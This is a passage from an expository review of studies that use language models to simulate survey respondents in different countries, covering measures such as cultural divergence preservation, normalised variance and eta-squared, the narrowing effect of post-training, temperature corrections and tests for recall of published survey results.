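GPT-4.1 mini got the average of people's general views almost exactly right but ranked the countries less accurately than any other model. On uses of AI at work, it shifted the average about as much as Claude did, but its correlation was far lower. For some models, these correlations are higher than Wang's typical correlation, but the questions are different and the descriptions included people's trust in institutions and their views of the European Union. The study had no run that left out the country, so it can't show how much the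 country's name contributed.

The same study includes a clear case of exaggerated differences, though between education groups rather than countries. On general views, Grok's group averages correlated at 0.98 with the human ones but were spread 3.4 times as widely. The correlation alone would have suggested that Grok had reproduced the differences almost perfectly.

### Cultural Divergence Preservation

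The scores so far compare country means. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, instead compare the full distributions of answers, in a study released in September 2026. Their measure, CDP for short, takes three steps:

1. For each question, average the countries' distributions, giving every country equal weight.
2. Measure how far each country's distribution is from that average, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. Averaging over countries and questions gives the "cultural divergence".
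3. Divide the cultural divergence of the simulation by that of the human data.

A CDP of 100% means the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones. A lower figure means they differ less, which the study calls flattening, and a higher one means they differ more, which it calls caricature.

Chae and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B, Llama 2 13B and two Qwen 3.5 models with three kinds of prompt. The simplest prompt described "an average human being" born and living in a given country. Another gave the model a character, which a language model had written from a one-line description and a country. The most detailed prompt listed a person's demographics, personality, beliefs, social life and habits. The researchers simulated 300 respondents for each combination of model, prompt and country. The simulated respondents answered six World Values Survey questions for six countries and a 50-item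 personality test for three. The table shows the range of CDP across the four models.

| Prompt | World Values Survey | Personality test |
|---|---|---|
| Country only | 184–461% | 265–501% |
| Expanded character | 44–99% | 48–81% |
| Detailed profile | 14–28% | 31–59% |

The detailed profiles shrank the differences in every case, probably in part because the team drew traits such as religion and political leaning from the same list for every country. A simulated Kenyan was therefore no more likely to be religious than a simulated German. Profiles based on real respondents wouldn't have this fault.

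Yet the detailed profiles usually came closest to each country's human answers, with the smallest average divergence in six of the eight combinations of model and survey. This can happen because real countries differ fairly little on this measure. On the World Values Survey questions, giving every country the same international distribution would produce a divergence of only 0.022 from the human data. The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.085, almost four times as much. A model can therefore get much closer to the human answers while losing most of the differences between countries.

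CDP also overstates how much differences shrink or grow, because the divergence rises roughly with the square of the distance. When Chae and colleagues moved every human distribution 20% of the way towards the average, CDP fell to 62%, not 80%. A CDP of 25% therefore means the differences are about half their real size.

A simulation can have a CDP near 100% and still be inaccurate. Gemma scored 99% on the World Values Survey with expanded characters, but only because its errors happened to cancel out. It nearly doubled Kenya's divergence from the average and more than halved Australia's and India's. As Chae and colleagues acknowledge, CDP also ignores direction, so two countries could swap places without changing it.

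CDP can rise even when the country means are close together, so the very high figures for the country-only prompt need not contradict the compression that Wang found. Suppose everyone in one simulated country answers 5 out of 10 and everyone in another answers 6. The means are only one point apart, but the two distributions have no answers in common, so their cultural divergence is 0.31, about 14 times the human figure for the World Values Survey questions. The country-only prompt gives all 300 respondents the same description, so their answers are likely to cluster like this. The high figures may therefore come mostly from a lack of disagreement within each simulated country rather than from exaggerated differences between countries.

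## Comparing the spread of opinion inside each country

A simulation can get every country's mean right and still show agreement where people are evenly divided.

### Measuring the spread

The variance of people's answers measures how much they disagree, but it depends on the length of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore use a normalised variance:

normalised variance = variance of the answers / largest possible variance on that scale

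The variance is largest when half the people choose the lowest option and half choose the highest. It then equals (highest − lowest)² / 4, which is 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 20.25 on a scale from 1 to 10. For answers about divorce, the normalised variance is about 0.26 in both Pakistan and Sweden.

Pakistanis and Swedes have opposite opinions on divorce, so matching the variance clearly isn't enough. The Wasserstein-1 distance compares the whole distributions. If F(k) is the share of people who chose option k or a lower one, and G(k) is the same share in the simulation, then on a five-point scale

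distance = |F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + |F(3) − G(3)| + |F(4) − G(4)|

This is the average number of scale points answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The table gives an invented example of a divided country and two simulations of it.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Normalised variance | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 40% | 3 | 0.85 | 0 |
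| Everyone in the middle | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Evenly spread | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3 | 0.50 | 0.6 |

Both simulations have the right mean, but the evenly spread one is much closer to the real country. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Chae and colleagues used, ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers 5, the divergence is the same for a simulation in which everyone answers 4 as for one in which everyone answers 1. The Wasserstein distance, which takes order into account, is 1 for the first simulation and 4 for the second.

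Jian and colleagues found no consistent link between how divided a country was and how accurately models simulated it. They measured how far similar groups of people within a country differed in their answers, and correlated this with the models' accuracy for that country. With prompts in the local language, the median correlation over eight models was 0.18, with a range of −0.14 to 0.31.

### How much of the variation country explains

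Most disagreement about values is between people in the same country. Estimates of how much of the variation culture explains range from 2% to 36%, depending partly on the subject. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* counts a share above 15% as high. It uses survey answers from 147,260 people in 88 countries and finds that countries differ a lot on religion and sexuality but much less on economic values and on science and technology.

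The usual measure of this share is eta-squared:

η² = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries)

It is 0 if every country has the same mean, and 1 if countries differ but everyone within a country gives the same answer.

Some studies find that models make countries look too similar, and others find that models treat nationality as too important. These findings seem to conflict, but both can be true of the same model, as in this invented example:

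| | Variance between countries | Variance within countries | Share explained by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Model | 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% |

In the model's simulated answers, the standard deviation between countries is 71% of its real value, while the standard deviation within countries is only 25% of its real value. Nationality therefore predicts a simulated person's answer far better than a real person's, even though the simulated countries differ less from each other.

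A model overstates the share of variation in opinion that country explains whenever it shrinks the spread within countries by a larger factor than the spread between them. Eriksson and colleagues found that models produced only about half of the real spread between societies. If those models produced less than half of the real spread within societies, they would still overstate country's share.

### Testing for exaggerated differences between groups

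*When Synthetic Users Fail*, released in July 2026 by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng, compares these shares directly. Its stereotyping index is

Δη² = η² of the model's answers − η² of people's answers

In the invented example, the index is 0.67 − 0.20 = 0.47. A positive index means a person's group predicts the model's answers better than it predicts real people's answers. An index of 0 doesn't mean the spread is right, because a model that halved both kinds of spread would also score 0.

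Chen and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used 16 World Values Survey (WVS) questions in 63 countries and 10 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers only the United States. For the WVS questions, each prompt gave a real respondent's age group, sex, education, type of settlement and country. One version asked for a single answer and another for the probability of each option. The team ran every prompt twice.

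The table shows the WVS results for the single-answer prompt. An index counts as clearly positive if its 95% confidence interval lies above zero.

| Model | Median index | Clearly positive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.087 | 30 of 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.107 | 31 of 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.136 | 31 of 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.030 | 22 of 32 |

Chen and colleagues describe these as 32 question-country combinations and conclude that three of the four models exaggerate the effect of country in nearly all of them. But pairing 16 questions with country gives only 16 combinations, so the 32 must include another grouping, such as education. The medians therefore don't show how much the models exaggerated the effect of country alone.

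There is a more serious problem with the result for country. The models answered for only about 91 respondents per question, which is one or two per country. With groups this small, each country's average is mostly luck, and the luck counts as a difference between countries. If answers have nothing to do with country, the share that country appears to explain is still, on average,

(number of countries − 1) / (number of respondents − 1)

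With 91 respondents from 63 countries, the share expected by chance alone is 62/90, or 69%. Treating the two runs as independent respondents would lower it to 34%. The human share comes from about 89,000 respondents per question, so chance adds almost nothing to it. The index doesn't correct for this difference, and neither do the confidence intervals, because each resample has just as few people per country. A fairer comparison would calculate the human share from the same 91 people.

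The study's American results are much harder to dismiss. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, they explain about 10% among Americans and 60–69% in the models' answers. The survey has only seven categories of political views, so with about 100 respondents, chance alone would explain around 6% of the variation. The models clearly exaggerate how much politics divides Americans on these questions. They may well do the same with nationality, but the WVS sample is too small to show by how much.

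Asking for probabilities brought the overall distribution of answers much closer to the human one. Sonnet's Jensen-Shannon divergence on the WVS questions fell from 0.274 to 0.037, but its median stereotyping index barely changed, from 0.107 to 0.103. Llama 70B's index fell from 0.136 to 0.054. A simulation can therefore get the overall mix of answers about right and still divide them too neatly between groups.

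The profiles didn't help the models predict individuals either. A lookup table that gave the most common answer among real people with similar demographics was right 38.8% of the time on the WVS questions. With the single-answer prompt, the models were right between 17.0% and 24.9% of the time.

### A study that points the other way

In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, country probably explains too little of the variation in the simulated answers. The spread between country means was only 0.22 to 0.28 times the human figure, while the spread within each country was 0.57 to 0.61 times the human figure. Applying ratios of 0.28 and 0.6 to the invented population above would give a variance of 0.08 between countries and 1.44 within them, and country's share of the total variance would fall from 20% to about 5%.

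Most of that variation within countries was random, though. When Wang repeated the simulation, differences between runs accounted for 95% of the variance within countries. A respondent's biographical details had almost no effect on how their simulated answers differed from those of compatriots. The typical correlation between simulated and real answers within a country was at most 0.03, compared with 0.21 for a regression using five demographic facts.

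The share of variation that country explains (η²) therefore depends heavily on how a researcher collects the answers. Wang used a temperature of 0.7, which adds random variation within countries. If a prompt names only the country and the temperature is 0, every simulated person in a country gives the same answer, so country explains 100% of the variation. A researcher who reports η² for a model should also report the temperature and what the prompt said about each person.

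### Adding disagreement without moving the mean

The value profiles of Abels and colleagues, each based on a real respondent's answers, gave more varied answers than prompts that only named a country. The answers were still much less varied than people's. Raising the temperature is the obvious remedy. If p_k is the model's probability for option k, a temperature of T changes it to

p_k^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all options)

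A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal. On an ordered scale, this usually also moves the mean towards the middle, which would make devout and secular countries look more alike.

Abels and colleagues correct the drift by tilting the flattened probabilities towards one end of the scale:

q_k = p_k^(1/T) × exp(β × r_k) / (sum of the same product over all options)

Here r_k is the option's number, such as 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. A positive β gives more weight to higher options, and a negative β gives more to lower ones. A computer searches for the value of β that restores the original mean. Of all the distributions with that mean, the resulting distribution is the closest to the flattened one in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

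Suppose a model gives five options the probabilities in the first row of this table:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.050 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 3.93 | 0.45 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.081 | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.511 | 0.181 | 3.61 | 1.28 |
| Temperature 2, tilted | 0.036 | 0.059 | 0.102 | 0.545 | 0.258 | 3.93 | 0.91 |

A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root, divided by the sum of the square roots, 1.749. Option 4's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.894 / 1.749 = 0.511, and the mean falls by about a third of a point. A tilt of about 0.29 brings the mean back to 3.93 by multiplying the weight of each option by 1.34 relative to the option below it. The tilt removes some of the added variance, but the final variance is still twice the original, and the normalised variance has risen from 0.11 to 0.23.

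The right temperature depends on how much people disagree, so the method needs human data. For each test question, Abels and colleagues chose the temperature using people's answers to all the other questions. After the correction, the normalised variances were much closer to the human ones. The errors in the country means stayed the same, as the method guarantees. The method also needs the model's probability for every option, which some companies don't provide, and a scale on which a mean makes sense.

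Lowering the temperature isn't a good alternative. Abels and colleagues found that temperatures below 1 increased the errors in the country means for every kind of prompt. Researchers who record only the most likely answer may therefore lose accuracy on the means as well as the spread.

### What the correction cannot repair

The correction preserves the mean, including any error in it. It has no effect on yes/no questions, because the mean determines the share of people who say yes, so the tilt reverses the temperature's effect.

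Changing the temperature also can't produce a divided country from a model whose answers cluster in the middle. If the probabilities on a five-point scale peak at 3 and fall off equally on both sides, the mean stays at 3 without any tilt, and 3 remains the most likely answer at every temperature. The flattest possible result gives each option 20% and has a variance of 2, while a country split evenly between 1 and 5 has a variance of 4.

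The correction makes each simulated person's answer less predictable, but it doesn't move different people's average answers further apart. If religious and secular people disagree sharply about abortion and the model understates that gap, the correction can restore the total disagreement only by adding random variation within both groups. A researcher who then compared the groups would still find them too similar.

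Correcting the spread within countries can expose a problem that was not visible in the share of variance explained by country. In the earlier invented example, the model's variance was 0.5 between countries and 0.25 within them. Raising the variance within countries to the human value of 4 would reduce country's share from 67% to 11%, well below the human share of 20%, because the model's country means were too close together. Correcting the means requires a separate adjustment based on human country means.

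### How later training narrows the answers

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, which produces a base model. They then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, a step called post-training. There is good evidence that post-training reduces the variety of the model's answers.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 base models with versions trained to follow instructions. It scored how closely each model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers, with 100 for a perfect match and 0 for doing no better than giving every option the same probability. Instruction training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and on the most divisive questions the base models did better. The correlation between disagreement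 and improvement was −0.94, though the paper plotted averages over groups of questions, which show less scatter than individual questions would.

One proposed explanation for this pattern is that the two kinds of training reward different things. If 60% of the relevant text supports a policy and 40% opposes it, a base model is penalized heavily for giving opposition almost no probability, so it learns to give both views substantial probability. Training based on human preferences instead rewards answers that people rate highly. A model can do well by always giving one such answer, even if other answers are common in the population.

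Hu and colleagues estimate that instruction training lowered scores by 1.74 points by making answers less varied, but raised them by 6.46 points in other ways, probably because the models followed the task better. Some of the difference may come from the method, since the team read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the instruction-trained models to state percentages.

### Following one model through its training

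*The Limits of Simulated Societies*, published by Rojin Ziaei in September 2026, examines how training affects the spread of answers within 12 countries. It uses six WVS questions and 10,000 respondent-question pairs. Each prompt contains a persona of about 60 words that gives the respondent's age, gender, country, religion, trust in others, community involvement and rough position on the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map.

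The main measure is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the human answers. Ziaei calculates this ratio for each country and question and averages the ratios. A ratio of 0.5 means the simulated answers have half the standard deviation of the human answers, or a quarter of the variance. The models answered at a temperature of 0.

Ziaei followed Llama 3.1 70B, a base model, through the three stages of post-training that turned it into Tulu 3. In the first stage, the model learned from examples of good responses to instructions. The second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. The third rewarded the model for correct answers to tasks that a program can check. Ziaei also made a separate version by training the post-DPO model on WVS answers. In the table, the Western countries are Australia, Germany,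 Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States.

| Version | Exact answers correct | Spread ratio | Spread ratio, Western | Spread ratio, other | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| After instruction examples | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| After checkable tasks | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
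| DPO version trained on WVS answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

Nearly all the loss happened in the first training stage, which halved the spread and raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. The same stage opened a large gap between Western and other countries. The base model can't take part in a chat, so its prompt had a different format, which may account for some of the change.

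The base model's wide spread is only partly a strength, because its answers were further from respondents' actual answers, on average, than those of any later version. It was also right slightly less often than always giving the most common answer to each question, which was right 52.6% of the time. Still, its overall distributions were the closest to the human ones.

### Training on survey answers

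For the last version in the table, Ziaei trained the model on 100,000 examples from 15 WVS questions that weren't in the test. Each example paired a respondent's answer with a different answer from someone else, and the training taught the model to prefer the respondent's own. Accuracy rose by 8.2 percentage points and the Wasserstein distance improved from 0.69 to 0.55, but the spread ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50.

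The losses were very uneven. The ratio was between 0.70 and 0.87 in the five Western countries, but only 0.25 in Kenya, 0.16 in Ethiopia and 0.11 in Nigeria. One question asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, while the real mean was 3.44 in Kenya (standard deviation 2.95) and 2.23 in Nigeria. GPT-4o's answers had no spread on this question either, so both models removed the disagreement within countries and the differences between them.

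However, even an ideal prediction from these personas would have a spread ratio well below 1. People with the same persona often disagree, but a model that gives one answer per persona can't reproduce that disagreement. Ziaei estimates that perfectly predicting the average answer for each persona would give a ratio of only about 0.31, so the overall figure of 0.50 isn't low by that standard. The ratios for Western countries are about twice what the personas can explain, so some of that spread must be error. The evidence of lost variation is strongest for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, where ideal predictions would give ratios of 0.31, 0.38 and 0.33.

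### Changing what the training rewards

Ziaei also trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, in four ways. Two of them used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries several answers and learns from the reward each one receives.

| Training on WVS answers | Exact answers correct | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 0.73 |
| Imitating respondents' answers | 52.9% | 0.68 |
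| DPO | 53.0% | 0.62 |
| GRPO, rewarding accuracy | 38.6% | 0.70 |
| GRPO, rewarding common answers | 47.5% | 0.21 |

The last method was meant to restore the human distribution by rewarding each answer according to how common it was among people in the same country, relative to the most common answer. But this reward is highest when the model always gives the most common answer. If 60% of people choose 4 and 40% choose 5, an answer of 4 gets a reward of 1 and an answer of 5 gets 0.67. A model that always answers 4 averages 1, while one that reproduces the 60–40 split averages 0.87. The collapse to 0.21 is therefore expected from this reward, and doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't preserve disagreement. A better test would reward a whole set of answers for matching the human distribution, instead of rewarding each answer separately.

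### Trying to restore the spread afterwards

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of the answers from the 70B model trained on WVS data, and its spread ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51. The model evidently put almost all its probability on one answer to most prompts. Ziaei didn't test temperatures above 1, which flatten a model's probabilities in Abels and colleagues' method. Higher temperatures would eventually increase the spread, but much of the added variation would be random.

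Replacing about 5% of the model's answers with answers from the untrained Qwen model worked somewhat better. On a separate part of the test data, the spread ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.54 to 0.51. Nigeria's ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.36. Qwen on its own was right only 39% of the time, so some of the added spread was probably error.

Ziaei also asked GPT-4o for the probability of each answer and drew one answer at random for each respondent. This raised the spread ratio from 0.61 to 1.34, which is too high, but it reduced the Wasserstein distance from 0.63 to 0.57. The ratio rose from 0 to 1.02 on the question about beating one's wife. It rose to 2.02 on the importance of family, where nearly everyone agrees, so the simulated answers varied more than the real ones.

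Accuracy fell from 51.2% to 39.5%, but the drop isn't necessarily a defect. When people split 60–40, a simulation that always gives the majority answer is right 60% of the time, while one that draws answers at random in those proportions is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Choosing a simulation by its accuracy on individuals therefore favours one in which everybody agrees.

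## Checking whether a match extends beyond familiar survey questions

The results of the World Values Survey are public, and so are decades of books and news reports about them. A model that puts Pakistan's mean rating of divorce at about 2.3 would get the same score whether it learned that number in training, inferred it from other writing about Pakistani religion and family life, or just associated Pakistan with conservatism.

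Asking a question nobody has asked before would help distinguish models that recall survey results from those that infer attitudes from other writing or rely on stereotypes. A model that relies on recall would have no results to draw on. One that infers attitudes from other writing should do about as well as it did on the old questions, while one that relies on a stereotype would do well only where the country fits the stereotype.

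Errors on familiar questions give some clues about whether models are repeating survey results. The models that greatly overstated how many Japanese people want children to learn hard work were clearly not reciting the survey. But Daryani and colleagues found that models fit surveys from several years ago better than the latest ones, which is what we would expect if the models had learned from old results or commentary.

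### Four ways to test for recall

The cleanest test uses a survey conducted after the model's training data ends. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) does this with a survey on the 2025 German federal election. Meta had released all the Llama 3 models in the test before the interviews began, so their training data is unlikely to include the results. But the task was to predict how individual Germans voted, so the study didn't test whether the models reproduce differences between countries.

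Testing a model on a recent values survey doesn't rule out recall of older results. New survey waves repeat many old questions, and most answers change slowly, so an old figure will often be nearly right. The informative questions are those on which opinion has changed. For example, a model that repeated Pew's 2013 figure on Kenyan attitudes to divorce would be 29 points off for 2025.

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a study of forecasting, models were more accurate on questions about events settled before their training data ended, by margins ranging from 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Mini to 26 for Claude Sonnet. The gap may well be different for questions about attitudes, since an event such as an election has a single result that newspapers report repeatedly.

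Comparing older and newer models on the same survey can confuse the effect of exposure to the questions with that of general ability, because newer models are usually better at everything. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) encountered this problem with standard AI benchmarks, and found a stable effect of exposure only after comparing groups of models that overlapped in ability.

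Researchers can also write new questions and keep them unpublished until the models have answered. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that simulation breaks down on scenarios too far from the training data, and unpublished questions would test that claim. They are expensive, though, because researchers have to interview people in several countries.

Rewording an existing question is cheaper, but a model may recognise a light paraphrase, and a heavier one may change how people would answer. The best version deliberately changes what the question asks, for example from divorce in general to divorce when the couple has small children, and surveys people with the new question too.

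Finally, researchers can ask the model for the published figure. A model that can state a country's published mean probably didn't need to infer it. Failing to state the mean is less informative, because a model can be influenced by a figure it can't quote. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) reports this kind of test on 180 research papers. Claude Opus 4.7 said it recalled 14 of them, but never gave an effect size within 0.20 of the correct one.

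Prompts that ask what percentage of a population would choose each option are close to asking for the published table. They often give the most accurate results, but some of that accuracy could come from recall.

Few studies have run any of these tests on differences between countries, and none seems to have asked new attitude questions of both models and people in several countries.

### Giving the model the wrong name with the right data

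*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) is the closest attempt. Its human benchmark was a survey in which Gallup asked people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income to fight climate change, and how many of their compatriots they thought would. Four models predicted the average answer to the second question. The table shows their average errors in percentage points.

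| Model | Country's name only | Name and people's own willingness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 |

To test for recall, Powdthavee and Geiger gave the models a full set of facts about each country, including people's willingness, income and education, but attached the wrong country's name. The models' errors changed by less than one point. When the researchers reversed the willingness figures, so that high became low, the errors rose by 5.3 points for GPT, 3.8 for Gemini and 1.6 for Llama. They conclude that the models reason from the data rather than retrieve stored values.

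That is a fair reading of the prompts that contained data, at least for those three models. Claude, the most accurate of the four, hardly reacted to the reversed figures either (0.8 points, not significant). The test also doesn't cover the prompts that contained only a name, which are the ones that correspond to cultural prompting. A model doesn't need to recall anything when the prompt includes the relevant figures.

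When given only a country's name, though, Claude may have had little success. Its error was 7.6 points, no better than the error of very roughly 7 points that would come from giving every country the same international average. That estimate is based on two results. A regression on eight national facts accounted for 59% of the variation between countries, and a regression tested on countries not used to fit it was off by 4.8 points. With all the facts in the prompt, Claude did about as well as the regression.

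### Public health attitudes

Gao, Feng and Jahng (2025), in *Implicit bias in digital health*, acknowledge that the survey questions were probably in the models' training data. They put 42 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3, 100 times each, in English and Chinese. They define health attitudes broadly, to include views on family, trust and technology. They report accessing the models in May 2024 but give the models' knowledge cutoff as the end of 2024, so it isn't clear which versions they tested.

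Most of the study concerns default answers. When asked whether the government should put health spending ahead of tax cuts, 60% of Chinese respondents, 49% of Americans and 71% of New Zealanders chose spending. Qwen 3, asked in Chinese, chose it every time. On average across all the questions, a model's most common answer made up over 80% of its replies to each one. This consistency probably explains much of why the models matched people best on questions where people agreed.

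The models also matched internet users better than non-users, and well-connected countries better than others. Gao, Feng and Jahng argue that recall of survey results can't easily explain such patterns because it would raise all the scores equally. But that assumes the models saw as much text about one country as another. Training text surely contains more discussion of American survey results than of Lebanese ones, so recall could produce the same patterns. Gao, Feng and Jahng suggest paraphrasing the questions in future work.

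The study uses cultural prompting in one small extra test, in which GPT-5 answered as a member of each of three groups. For Lebanese women over 50, the match with human answers to the same questions rose from 0.32 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect, and the match also improved for the other two groups. Most of the studies below have no such human answers for comparison. However, the test scored each group separately, so it can't show whether GPT-5 reproduced the differences between groups. The description also changed country, sex and age together.

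### Advice in ten countries

Replacing survey questions with situations makes memorised survey figures less useful to the model. It also leaves the researcher without human answers for comparison, unless they collect new ones.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* includes no human answers to its ten dilemmas, which include whether to leave an unhappy marriage and whether to report a relative to the authorities. Two other models scored the AI advice on these dilemmas from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). The scoring instructions named the user's country, so some of the differences between countries may come from the scoring models' biases about those countries.

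The comparison of languages within each country is more reliable, since the scorers saw the same country name both times. When the user said "I am from India" or the equivalent, switching from English to the local language made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice did not change significantly. Both effects are small on a five-point scale, and the translations came from Google Translate.

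The main result is that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values. That figure comes from comparing a score for the advice with a score built from WVS answers to other questions, and a 4 on one scale may not mean the same as a 4 on the other.

The WVS scores also look wrong. South Korea scores far higher than the United States on acceptance of divorce (3.67 against 2.10), although Americans were much more accepting in the survey itself. The study cites question 45 as the source for this item, but in the seventh wave that question is about greater respect for authority. Japan gets the maximum of 5 on the divorce item. Without it, Japan's overall score would be 3.84 and that of the United States 3.87, so Japan would no longer be the most individualist of the ten countries.

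Japan was the only country where the advice seemed too collectivist, which the study attributes to an outdated stereotype. Models may well have learned such a stereotype, but these scores are poor evidence of it.

### Dilemmas built from the map's questions

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, turned the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map into 600 two-option dilemmas. The question on religion, for example, became a dilemma about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. They tested three small models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 3 4B) on Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam, and measured the probability of each option instead of recording a single choice.

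The cultural prompts gave the model either a country's name or a profile of its average WVS answers. The name alone had little effect. For example, Qwen's distance from India's position on the map fell from 3.59 to 3.48 with the name and to 2.40 with the profile. Some of the profiles contain strange errors. The Danish one describes a person who is "not very happy" and the Mexican one a person who is "not at all happy", though both populations usually report being happy. Whoever wrote the profiles may have read the happiness scale backwards.

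Dang and colleagues also changed the models' values from the inside, a technique called activation steering. At each layer, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, its activations. They ran each training dilemma once with, say, the secular option and once with the traditional one, and averaged the differences between the two sets of activations. This gave a direction, v, which they then added to the activations while the model answered new dilemmas:

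new activations = old activations + α × v

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Steering combined with the profile brought Qwen to within 0.63 of India's position. But Dang and colleagues had used a separate set of dilemmas to choose the α that brought the model closest to each country's human position. The result therefore shows that they could move a model to a known position on the map, but not that the model could predict India's position without human data.

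Pushing a model along one axis also moved it along the other, by 0.72 to 0.81 units for each unit of intended movement. Adding the profile lowered this to between 0.53 and 0.74. Dang and colleagues point out that the axes are related among real countries too, with a correlation of 0.474. If countries are equally spread out on both axes, one that is a unit higher on the first is on average about 0.47 units higher on the second. The models seem to link the axes more strongly than that. Such a model would tend to misplace countries with unusual combinations of values, such as secular countries that put security ahead of self-expression. This is worth taking seriously because Khan and colleagues found that countries alike on one or two of Hofstede's dimensions may differ on the others.

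Only 65 people, all Vietnamese, answered the dilemmas, and they also answered the ten original questions. Dang and colleagues used their answers to check whether the dilemmas measure the intended values, and reported a significant relationship between the two sets of answers for six of the ten. For one of the six, trust in other people, the correlation was negative (−0.30), so people who expressed more trust tended to choose the less trusting option. The study can show that models move towards a country's survey position, but not that they reproduce how Danes and Indians would differ in these situations, because nobody from the other three countries answered the dilemmas.

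### Letting local people judge

Another approach is to ask people from the country whether a model's reply is appropriate. *Evaluating the cultural alignment of multilingual LLMs in typical Japanese workplace scenarios* (Gao, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 situations written in Japanese. In one, a junior employee notices an error in a senior colleague's report just as a meeting is ending. People with at least a year's full-time experience in a Japanese company rated the replies of five models in 1,718 sessions.

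Microsoft's Phi-4 came first with 3.50 out of 5, ahead of LLM-jp, a model developed in Japan, with 3.43. Llama 3.1 8B came last with 3.33. The raters gave LLM-jp's replies good marks for polite language but lower ones for collectivist values (3.15, compared with 3.48 for Phi-4). The team concludes that correct honorifics can mask a poor understanding of what the situation requires. That is plausible, but LLM-jp beat Phi-4 on politeness by only 0.004 points, and it scored highest on balancing a colleague's well-being against the team's goals.

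The prompts described a Japanese workplace, which is a form of cultural prompting, but the study had no second country for comparison. It also had no replies from Japanese employees, so we don't know whether 3.5 is a good score. People may prefer a more tactful reply than they would have given themselves, so their approval doesn't show that the models reply as they would. Mixing in replies written by real employees, and replies the models wrote for an American office, would address most of these problems.

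Some tests use situations for which there are human data from several societies, such as the study of everyday norms by Eriksson and colleagues. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of attempts to validate simulated participants, *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* compared average offers and acceptance rates in bargaining games with ethnographic records from small-scale societies. Those human results had already been published, though, so a match could reflect recall.

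### Whether related answers hang together

A model that recalled every published average could still get the correlations between answers wrong. Suppose half the people in a country are religious and half oppose abortion. If 45% are religious and oppose abortion, and another 45% are not religious and don't oppose it, the two answers have a correlation of 0.8. A simulation with 25% of people in each of the four combinations has the right average and spread on both questions, but a correlation of zero.

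Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested four small models on 143 WVS questions. He calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, both across survey respondents and across repeated runs of each model, and combined the differences between the two sets of correlations into one distance. Between countries, this distance ranged from 0.64 (China and Iran) to 0.95 (the United States and Iran). When Mistral 7B reasoned before answering, its average answers were about as close to American averages as another Western country's, but its correlation distance was 1.62.

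He named no country in the prompts, so the result is about the models' default answers. It is also a hard test, because repeated runs of one prompt differ only by chance, and there is no particular reason to expect them to vary the way people do. Using personas based on real respondents would be a fairer test.

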